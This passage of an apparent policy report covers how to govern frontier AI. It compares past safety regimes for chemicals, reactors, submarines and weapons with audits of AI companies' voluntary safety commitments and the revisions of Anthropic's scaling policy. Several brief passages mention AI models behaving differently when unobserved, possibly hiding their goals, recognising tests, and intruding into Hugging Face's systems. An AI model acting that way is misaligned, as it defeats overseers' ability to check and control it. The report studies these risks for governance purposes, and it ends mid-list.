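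That figure assumes the two people predict different events, most of them not rare. If both predicted the same events, all with true probabilities below 1%, about a thousand forecasts would probably be enough. Nobody has such a record for AI disasters, and skill at predicting elections or lab results may not carry over to them.

They also expect the errors to be mostly overestimates. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Once a tournament has published its medians, later forecasters may adjust only slightly from them, so that forecasts converge because of anchoring rather than knowledge.

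Anchoring is a concern for the studies above. The Delphi experts saw charts of one another's answers, and the survey filled in their own earlier answers for them. In the biology follow-up, views on outbreak risk moved closer together after the trial, but some of that agreement may have come from copying, because Parry and colleagues had shown people the other forecasts along with the results.

The objection is strongest against the LEAP estimates for 2100, which concern an unprecedented event and which nobody can score for decades. It is weaker against the biology study, because epidemics and laboratory accidents have happened before and researchers can test individual steps of the argument, as Active Site did. That test showed that the forecasters were badly wrong on one step, and they changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts that are easier to check, such as when AI will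 reach a certain milestone, and Narayanan co-wrote the paper that introduced LEAP.

One reader of the essay replied that uncertainty about existential risk also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's own position. They maintain that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, but it's hard to see how they can know this if nobody can estimate that risk. They recommend policies that are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked whether policies shouldn't also have to be helpful if the risk is high.

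Another reader pointed out that climate policy has a fairly clear picture of what happens without mitigation, but AI does not, because making a system controllable is also part of making it a good product. "Business as usual" therefore keeps changing. Some of what the Delphi experts counted as extra effort in September 2025 may since have become normal practice. If so, a repeat of the study would find that mitigation adds less, even if the world had become safer.

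The dispute over the statistics rests on a disagreement about who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on those who would restrict what people may build, because they think a liberal state shouldn't limit freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On that view, an unreliable estimate of 10% is no reason to act. Drug regulators instead require the manufacturer to show that a product is safe before selling it. If the same rule applied to frontier AI, the lack of a reliable estimate would count against the developer.

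## Historical evidence from other dangerous technologies

Governments and companies have spent decades trying to control chemical plants, reactors, pathogens, bombs and warships, and researchers can measure the results. Nobody can yet check forecasts of AI catastrophe against outcomes.

### What treaties have achieved

Steven Hoffman of York University in Canada led the broadest study of whether treaties work, published in 2022. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman describes how the team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. Only 82 gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies statistically. The team ended up analysing 53 treaties, co-author Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

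Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but the team found no significant benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, shipping or security. Some may have done harm. Child labour, for example, tended to rise after countries joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. York University's *Do international treaties actually work?* (2022) suggests that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that they will face few consequences for breaking them. An AI company or government could sign a safety pledge for the same reason.

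Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only treaty design choice linked to better results. Enforcement means that a court, committee or other authority can impose a specific penalty, such as a fine or expulsion. This fits the inspection condition from game theory, which compares the expected penalty with the gain from cheating. Global Strategy Lab's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* found no association between greater effectiveness and complaint, oversight or transparency mechanisms. This weakens the case for trust-building measures, most of which are forms of transparency.

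The finding on enforcement is suggestive but not conclusive. It is strengthened by the fact that the researchers planned the comparison in *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants* in advance. But the study covered 53 treaties in six fields, an average of about nine per field, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. States may also accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, in which case enforcement would be partly a sign of willingness and only partly a cause of compliance.

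The study also found that treaties had larger effects when researchers evaluated them early. Effects were much smaller after ratification and absent after a treaty came into force. Hoffman and Poirier think the negotiations themselves change behaviour, through attention and contact between governments. Alternatively, governments may change their policies first and then sign a treaty that records the change.

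Poirier says agreements negotiated by fewer than about five countries seemed to have more impact. That is mildly encouraging for AI, since the United States and China do most of the frontier development. But a small agreement helps only until a country outside it catches up.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The industry's main US trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste, for example, but did not specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and by 2000 the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

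King and Lenox (2000) tested whether members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, reduced pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the reports on toxic releases that US plants must file with the government, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

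Members improved more slowly than non-members in the main analysis, though the difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have made the programme look successful.

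King and Lenox found that improvement sped up among non-members after 1990. The programme may have caused this by drawing critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members understates the programme's effect.

Later work suggests that the effect of self-regulation depends on the type of harm. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) followed 3,278 plants until 2001 and found that those whose owners had joined the self-regulation program polluted more than comparable plants. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used a similar method and found that membership reduced accidents. A plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own property, while pollution mostly harms other people. By the same logic, an AI company would work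 harder to prevent accidents in its own systems than to stop a customer from using its model to harm other people.

In 2005 the association made outside certification compulsory. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) compared members with non-members before and after the change, across 1,136 plants, and found no statistically significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. Accidents are rare enough that a real improvement could have gone undetected, but the result is a reason not to expect much from auditors alone. In Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, King lists third-party verification as one of several necessary conditions, along with credible sanctions, transparency and stakeholders who understand the industry.

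The programme did seem to protect the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that after it began, an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others. Companies can therefore benefit from a safety scheme even if it doesn't make them cleaner, which is a reason to be suspicious when an industry praises its own code.

### A nuclear inspectorate run by its own industry

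US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every two years, a team of about 20 people, some on loan from other utilities, inspects each nuclear site. The whole process takes five to six weeks. INPO then grades the site from 1 (best) to 5 and shows all the grades to the utilities' chief executives at a closed meeting. One executive called this "management by embarrassment". After investigating the 2010 spill, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described INPO in detail as a possible model for the oil industry.

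Plant owners have reasons beyond embarrassment to act on the findings of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Sites with good grades pay lower insurance premiums, and INPO reports serious problems to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO inspectors began reporting safety problems in December 1984, including staff asleep on the job. The owner responded too slowly, the NRC ordered a shutdown, and an industry panel convened by INPO condemned the owner's plan for restarting. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

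| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The company itself | Outside inspectors and staff from other utilities |
| Result of a bad report | Peer pressure and offers of help | Peer pressure, higher insurance costs, possible referral to the NRC |
| Number of members | About 180 companies | 26 utilities in 2011 |
| Profit from taking risks | Higher, since companies compete on cost | Lower, at first, because regulators set electricity prices |

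The safety record improved under INPO. Reactors had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and the commission reports a sixfold fall in collective radiation accident rates since the 1980s. INPO's contribution is hard to isolate because every utility with a reactor belonged to it, so there are no non-members to compare. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) credits INPO with a major role but also lists changes at the NRC, mergers that put plants under more experienced operators, and pricing rules that rewarded reliability.

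INPO's experience also suggests that publishing safety reports can make them less candid. It originally sent its plant evaluations to the whole industry, hoping to shame poor performers. Inspectors softened their language because chief executives were nervous about what the reports might reveal. INPO's head, James Ellis, told the oil spill inquiry that discussions became more candid after INPO began sending each report only to the plant's owner. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge the inspectors, and the Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether an industry-funded inspectorate can be impartial.

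Like nuclear power, frontier AI has a small number of leading companies. Taylor and Wolak think the nuclear utilities policed one another because the country could get its electricity elsewhere, so a single accident could have closed every plant. AI companies might also suffer from a rival's disaster, but it's less clear that governments would shut them all down. AI companies also have much more to gain from taking risks than a utility with regulated prices did.

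The commission warned against copying INPO for offshore drilling without changes, because drilling technology and locations keep changing and companies fear exposing trade secrets or breaking competition law. These problems apply to AI too, perhaps more strongly. A utility can lend an engineer to inspect a plant in another state with little commercial risk, but an AI company would be reluctant to let a rival's engineer see how it trains its models. The problems at Peach Bottom took more than three years to resolve, and an AI company can release several generations of models in that time.

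### Submarines

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, has a more convincing record than either industry scheme because submarine losses were common before it began. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling reports that from 1915 to 1963 the Navy lost about one submarine every three years to causes other than combat. After the USS Thresher sank in 1963, killing 129 people, the Navy began certifying all the design, materials and work that keep water out of a submarine or help it recover from flooding. By the commission's 2011 report, the Navy had not lost a certified submarine.

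At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 16 submarines in those 47 years, and the chance of losing none would have been about one in six million. That figure overstates the evidence, because submarines had been improving since 1915. But even if the rate had already fallen to one loss every ten years, the chance of losing none would have been only about 1%.

SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program, gives separate offices authority over cost, technical standards and safety. Managers responsible for the schedule can choose only from designs that the technical office has approved. An AI company could divide authority over its release decisions in the same way without waiting for a law. The Navy's knowledge of the hazard would be harder to copy. Its engineers knew that seawater had to stay out of the hull, whereas AI researchers are still looking for reliable ways to tell whether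 a model will follow its instructions.

### Germ weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention shows how badly an agreement can fail without verification. It opened for signature in 1972, took effect in 1975, and bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspectorate. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

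The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. From 1987, members of the convention exchanged yearly declarations about their laboratories, and the Soviet Union took part while its secret programme continued.

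The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet Biopreparat program who later defected, recalled that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were lying. Real restraint by one side does little to build trust if the other side can't check it.

Inspections might not have solved the problem. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a small laboratory is easy to hide. The United States rejected a draft inspection system in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose company secrets. AI research has the same difficulty, since an experiment that makes a model more useful can also make it more dangerous, and useful and dangerous research look alike from outside.

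### Nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has much stronger checks. Members without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors verify these declarations with measurements, seals and cameras. These inspections can still miss what a country doesn't declare. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the inspectors discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but countries don't have to accept it.

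In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. By 2025, nine did. The gap doesn't measure the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because his forecast may have been too pessimistic and many countries never wanted a bomb.

Comparing members with non-members doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose that 90 of 100 countries have no interest in nuclear weapons and all of them join. Of the ten that do want them, two join to look respectable. About 2% of members would then seek a bomb, compared with 100% of non-members, even if the treaty had no effect. This selection bias affects studies of most treaties.

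Countries that don't want nuclear weapons may be more likely to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so comparing members with non-members can overstate its effect. In a 2016 study, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this by using countries' records on many other treaties to estimate how willing each was to make such commitments. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is good evidence that the treaty helped, but a country's general willingness to sign treaties is an imperfect guide to how much it wants nuclear weapons.

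*The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), part of a dispute over how to estimate treaties' effects, argues that a treaty can both attract states that already mean to comply and hold them to it later, when they might be tempted to break it. Evidence of such selection doesn't mean that a treaty has no effect.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also relied partly on American power for enforcement. Taiwan had joined the treaty but ran a secret nuclear weapons programme, which it ended in 1988 under pressure from the United States after an insider revealed it. A similar AI treaty would probably need a powerful state willing to act on what inspectors or informants found.

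AI is closer to nuclear weapons than to germ weapons in what it takes to build. Scher and colleagues point out that frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and that few companies are involved in making them. Their draft treaty would therefore prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 top-end chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. But an inventory check that would reveal the theft of a kilogram of plutonium would not reveal the theft of a finished model, because a thief can copy the model and leave the original in place. The nuclear treaty also offered countries help with civilian reactors in return for giving up weapons. Separating the benefit from the danger would be harder with AI, because the same general abilities make a model both profitable and risky.

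### Warships at close quarters

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other closely and sometimes pretended to attack. The destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in May 1967. Both governments worried that an accident could start a battle, and in 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

The agreement required ships watching the other side's vessels to keep a safe distance, and barred crews from aiming guns or missiles at them or shining searchlights at the bridge. The navies agreed on signals for announcing manoeuvres and on advance warning of exercises that could endanger shipping. They also reported incidents to each other through naval attachés and met every year to discuss them.

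John Lehman, the US navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were much less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. The navies had continued to meet even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan damaged relations in other areas. But the agreement was part of a wider thaw between the two countries, so it may not have been the only cause of the decline. It also didn't end deliberate confrontations. In 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in a dispute over the right to sail there.

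The agreement required little of either side, which probably helped. Neither had to give up a ship or reveal a secret, both wanted to avoid accidents, and a captain could see at once whether the other ship was following the rules. Similar rules for AI might cover what a government does when one of its AI agents gets into another country's networks. It would be harder than at sea to tell who was responsible, as players in RAND's cyberattack scenario found when they had to guess between China and a rogue AI. Such an agreement would reduce the danger of accidental war but would not make the AI systems themselves safer.

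### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of a treaty that worked. Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30*, which is critical of most environmental treaties, credits it with phasing out 98% of ozone-depleting substances. This is consistent with the finding that environmental treaties have had no significant effect on average, since one treaty can do much better than the average.

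Several things made ozone depletion easier to address than most problems. A few chemical companies made most of the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main cause of ozone loss, and could develop and sell substitutes. Scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, so the danger was visible. The Montreal Protocol first committed its members to halving CFC use, and governments tightened it as substitutes improved. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and richer members later paid poorer ones to switch. Some of the reduction would have happened anyway, since the United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978.

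Scientists could also detect cheating from a distance. In 2018, they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. No government controlled the evidence, and nobody had to enter a factory to collect the air samples. A secret AI training run uses a lot of electricity, but it doesn't leave a chemical trace that other countries can measure.

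Frontier AI also has few producers at present, and governments could restrict the trade in chips as they did the trade in CFCs. The main difference is that CFCs were easier to replace. A refrigerator works about as well with a different coolant, so its owner lost little by giving up CFCs. Narrower AI systems could replace general ones for some jobs, but a company that gave up the most capable models would lose much of what its customers pay for.

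### What the past can't show

All these cases come from a world that survived, perhaps partly by luck. If the chance of a full-scale nuclear war had been 1% a year since 1945, there would still have been about a 45% chance of reaching 2025 without one. Nobody would be writing histories of arms control after such a war, so the record may make past safety measures look more effective than they were. Famous cases are also a biased sample, because people remember great successes and scandals more readily than agreements that made little difference.

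Most of the safety schemes here came after a disaster. INPO followed Three Mile Island, Responsible Care followed Bhopal, and SUBSAFE followed the loss of the Thresher. Even then, industries tended to learn narrow lessons. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found that tanker safety improved after the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill, but too little of the lesson reached deepwater drilling, where the next major spill occurred. If people irreversibly lost control of AI, they would have no chance to learn even narrow lessons from it.

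People less often take precautions before any disaster has happened. In 1974, leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and most researchers complied. In 1975, they met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules. The feared accidents never happened, but nobody can say whether this was because of the rules or because the experiments were less dangerous than people had thought.

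A more basic objection is that AI has no close precedent. Unlike reactors and submarines, it spreads by copying, changes within months, and might one day work against its own safeguards. The objection is weaker for adoption and compliance, which depend on people and organisations. Polluters joined Responsible Care to improve their image, and there is no reason to expect AI companies to act differently. But the objection is strong for the safeguards themselves. A reactor's containment building works equally well whether or not an inspector is watching, but nobody can yet be sure that an AI model will behave the same way when unobserved.

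## Audits of what AI companies promised and did

Some of the chemical industry's worst polluters joined Responsible Care, and the programme protected the industry's reputation whether or not their plants became cleaner. AI companies have also made many voluntary promises since 2023, and three groups of researchers have checked them point by point.

### Three audits

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

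The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), and Apple, the last company to sign, scored lowest, with four (13%). Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting threats from its own staff.

Some of the high marks mean little. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated images and audio, but half of them made no models of that kind and could pass without doing anything. All 16 reported what their models could do, which they would probably have done anyway to attract customers. The 52% figure doesn't show whether companies did anything they wouldn't have done without the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did to meet each commitment, partly to make this clearer.

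*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed what companies promised, not what they did. Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, scored 12 frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments ("we will") earned more than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and the median company 18%. All 12 scored zero on whether they promised not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%.

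A company that copied the best provision any of the 12 companies had adopted on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Companies could therefore close much of the shortfall without new science. Copying the best provisions would bring a company to 75% on governance, which includes audits and risk committees, but only 39% on defining and measuring acceptable risk. This fits the distinction Ziosi and colleagues drew between agreed practices that organisations neglect and problems that nobody has solved.

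The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader, covering nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts then graded the companies. Anthropic did best with a C+, while xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The weakest domain was existential safety, which covers preparation for extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The top grade there was D+, and six companies got an F. Reviewers noted that no company had run controlled trials of how far its flagship model helps people cause harm.

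The table compares six companies that appear in at least two of the audits. The last column uses the American grade-point scale, on which an A is worth 4.

| Company | White House commitments | Safety framework | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 |
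| xAI | did not sign | 16% | 0.65 |

The audits rank the companies in a fairly similar order but give them different scores. OpenAI met more than four-fifths of one standard and a third of another, so a company's absolute score depends heavily on how demanding the graders were.

### What the scores leave out

All three audits rely mainly on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute added news reports and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered, but it had to assume that official statements were true. Stelling and colleagues scored promises at face value, even though companies may not keep them. They cite xAI, which committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing them.

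Audits can just as easily underrate companies if they treat missing evidence as failure. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no evidence, although only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Companies can have good reason to keep quiet about how they protect model weights. If half of them had a security practice and a third of those published proof of it, the audit would record 17%. The 17% it actually recorded could therefore reflect poor security, secrecy or both. The Future of Life Institute didn't try to assess what companies spend on protecting weights, because companies rarely disclose it. Outsiders therefore know very little about how well weights are protected, even though a failure there would make most other safeguards ineffective.

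Graders' own views also affect the scores. Wang and colleagues' two scorers initially agreed on 76% of their 480 decisions, compared with the 50% expected from two people tossing coins. The institute let its reviewers decide how much weight to give each indicator, and one reviewer was Stuart Russell, whose views on AI risk made a generous grade for existential safety unlikely. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, which tests policy views more than safety practices. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that it then ranked third. To their credit, Stelling and colleagues disclosed this and published their reasoning for all 780 scores.

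The most serious problem is that nobody has shown that companies with higher scores are less likely to cause a catastrophe. Stelling and colleagues suggest that closing the gap between the median and 54% could make a substantial difference to safety, but this assumes that better frameworks are associated with lower risk. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care against the emissions of thousands of plants, but AI researchers have no equivalent record.

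OpenAI came first or second in all three audits, and in July 2026 its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. A single incident can't refute a ranking, especially since the most capable models have the most ways to cause trouble, but this one illustrates how much can be missing from public documents. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the incident. The newspaper had seen company emails, but none of the auditors had. Anthropic and OpenAI have recently allowed evaluators to work inside the companies, and these evaluators may see more of this kind of evidence.

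### How Anthropic's pause pledge changed

The pause pledge comes closer than any other promise in these frameworks to providing the power to stop that a sufficient strategy needs. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up.

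At first, the only exception based on competitors' behaviour was for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the second version, in October 2024, also let the company lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Version 3, in February 2026, dropped the pledge itself.

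The table compares version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the last of the old texts, with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which was still in force in early December 2026.

| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A model in training needs security that isn't ready | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | Anthropic recommends strong safeguards for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
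| Anthropic is clearly ahead with a "highly capable" model | The same rule | Anthropic will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every rival with such a model has strong safeguards | The same rule | Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own | Anthropic doesn't promise to delay but "would strongly consider" it |

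"Highly capable" means that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. The promises to delay don't cover a model with a narrower danger, such as one that could help a novice make a pathogen. For that danger, Anthropic promises to keep safeguards at least as strong as those it already has, whatever its rivals do.

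The last row is the most worrying because the race models predict that a leader will cut safety most when the race is close. Anthropic now promises to delay when it has a comfortable lead or when all its rivals are already careful. This is the strategy of a careful player in an assurance game, who holds back if the others do. It works only if Anthropic can find out what the others are doing, and the promise applies only when Anthropic has "strong evidence", which it may never get without verification.

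### The argument over version 3

Anthropic argues in the introduction to the new policy that total risk depends on every developer. It says that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive saying more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

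Anthropic (2026) said it also made the change because its thresholds hadn't worked as it had hoped. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that they were safe, but the results didn't prove that they were dangerous either. The company supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but such trials take so long that stronger models exist before the results arrive. Some of the safeguards it might need later could also be impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

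The old pledge also gave Anthropic an incentive to decide that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because admitting that it had would mean an expensive pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, added in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, though people could easily get the impression that it wasn't.

One of the institute's reviewers judged that the retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, were more ambivalent. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable, because breaking an explicit pledge would have brought scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. They also think a pause would have been a far more convincing warning than calling the risk high in a report and then justifying going ahead.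 But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

The collective action problem is real, since Scher and colleagues estimate that even a pause by the whole United States would last only about six months. This explains why Anthropic can't promise to wait as long as safety requires, but not why the company couldn't promise a delay of fixed length, which would set it back by a known amount. Williams and Freund suggest other feasible promises, such as a minimum number of staff for safety goals and board approval before a company deploys models above a certain capability.

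Anthropic says its old policy pushed it to develop the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, part of a set of safeguards it activated in May 2025. This is some of the best evidence that a voluntary framework has changed a safeguard, though it comes from the company with the most reason to believe it. Anthropic also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

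Anthropic has also kept some of the promises that replaced the pledge. Version 3 requires a public assessment of overall risk every three to six months. One appeared in February, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) followed in August. The August report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October, three months ahead of schedule, the company finished an automated system that finds ways around its biological weapons filters. The goal was for the system to match or beat everyone in the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses.

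But Anthropic chose that goal and judged its own success. Outside review of a risk report is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for a review.

### Weaker promises at other companies

Google DeepMind made its framework vaguer in 2025. According to Stelling and colleagues, the second version set one threshold at AI that substantially accelerated AI research, for example by doubling its 2020–2024 pace. The third version still refers to acceleration but omits the number and the dates. It also replaces the names of the councils responsible for safety decisions with "appropriate governance function". A new provision lets the company justify a release by comparing the added risk with that of competitors' models. A reviewer cited by the Future of Life Institute judged that Google DeepMind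 had in effect cancelled its earlier commitments to pause.

OpenAI's revised framework lets the company adjust its safety requirements in response to competitors, and its leadership can overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group. The evidence on Meta is more limited. One reviewer said that it had backslid on pausing but gave no details. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" make a threat possible, so Meta's model could fall below the threshold if a rival had an equally dangerous one. xAI's August 2025 revision changed several commitments from "would" to "may".

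The looser wording spread gradually. Anthropic's exception of October 2024 was one of the earliest examples. Google DeepMind's provision on competitors dates from September 2025, five months before Anthropic's version 3, so Anthropic's retreat in that version can't have started the trend.

Companies across the industry offer much the same defence. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, argues that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors use weaker safeguards. That is true, but standards that depend on competitors can fall without anyone breaking a promise. If four companies each promise to be no riskier than the riskiest of the other three, and one abandons its safeguards, the others are free to do the same. Vague wording is also legally attractive now that California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

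Anthropic explained its changes at length, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at Google DeepMind and xAI. This makes it hard to tell whether those two companies had learned something or wanted more freedom.

### Restraint in practice: Mythos

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but two months later it still held back a model. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Future of Life Institute reports that the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in virtually every major operating system and web browser. It could write working attacks without human guidance, and some runs cost less than $50.

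Anthropic withheld the model from the general public and most of its customers. It gave access to selected technology companies and to organisations that maintain widely used software, so they could fix the flaws before attackers found them. It also offered these partners up to $100 million in free use. It probably lost more than that in sales, though outsiders can't calculate the amount. Publicity and goodwill among large customers may have offset some of the loss.

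The wait lasted about two months, until Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards, to the public in June. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds, so the suspension was not part of Anthropic's own restraint.

The Mythos case is good evidence that a leading company will sometimes give up revenue to prevent harm, even when no rule requires it. But the circumstances were unusually favourable. Anthropic seemed to be ahead of its rivals at finding software flaws, so it was unlikely to lose the market by delaying briefly. Software companies could verify the danger by testing whether reported flaws were real. The delay was also clearly useful, because every repaired flaw made the eventual release safer. A model that might be hiding its goals would offer none of these advantages. Its developer might not be sure there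 was a problem, or know what to do with the extra time.

Anthropic also kept developing AI while it withheld Mythos. Withholding a release can prevent misuse by customers, but it does little to prevent theft of the weights or an accident inside the laboratory.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic went further on 30 November 2026, pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. It is too early to say how long the pause will last or whether any rival will follow. Like the Mythos decision, the pause concerns release, and a company can keep training models without releasing them.

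In February Anthropic weakened its promise, and in November it voluntarily did part of what it no longer promised to do, which makes it harder to judge companies by their written policies. This is better than breaking a pledge, but a rival deciding whether to slow down needs to know what Anthropic will do next year, and a voluntary pause that Anthropic can end at any time gives it little assurance.

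### The White House accord

After a meeting with President Trump in late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to Duball, the companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether those models behave as intended, and to give staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. They also promised to bring in independent evaluators and have a board-level committee review their progress.

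The accord originally had no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines that the companies and the administration agreed in December:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls.
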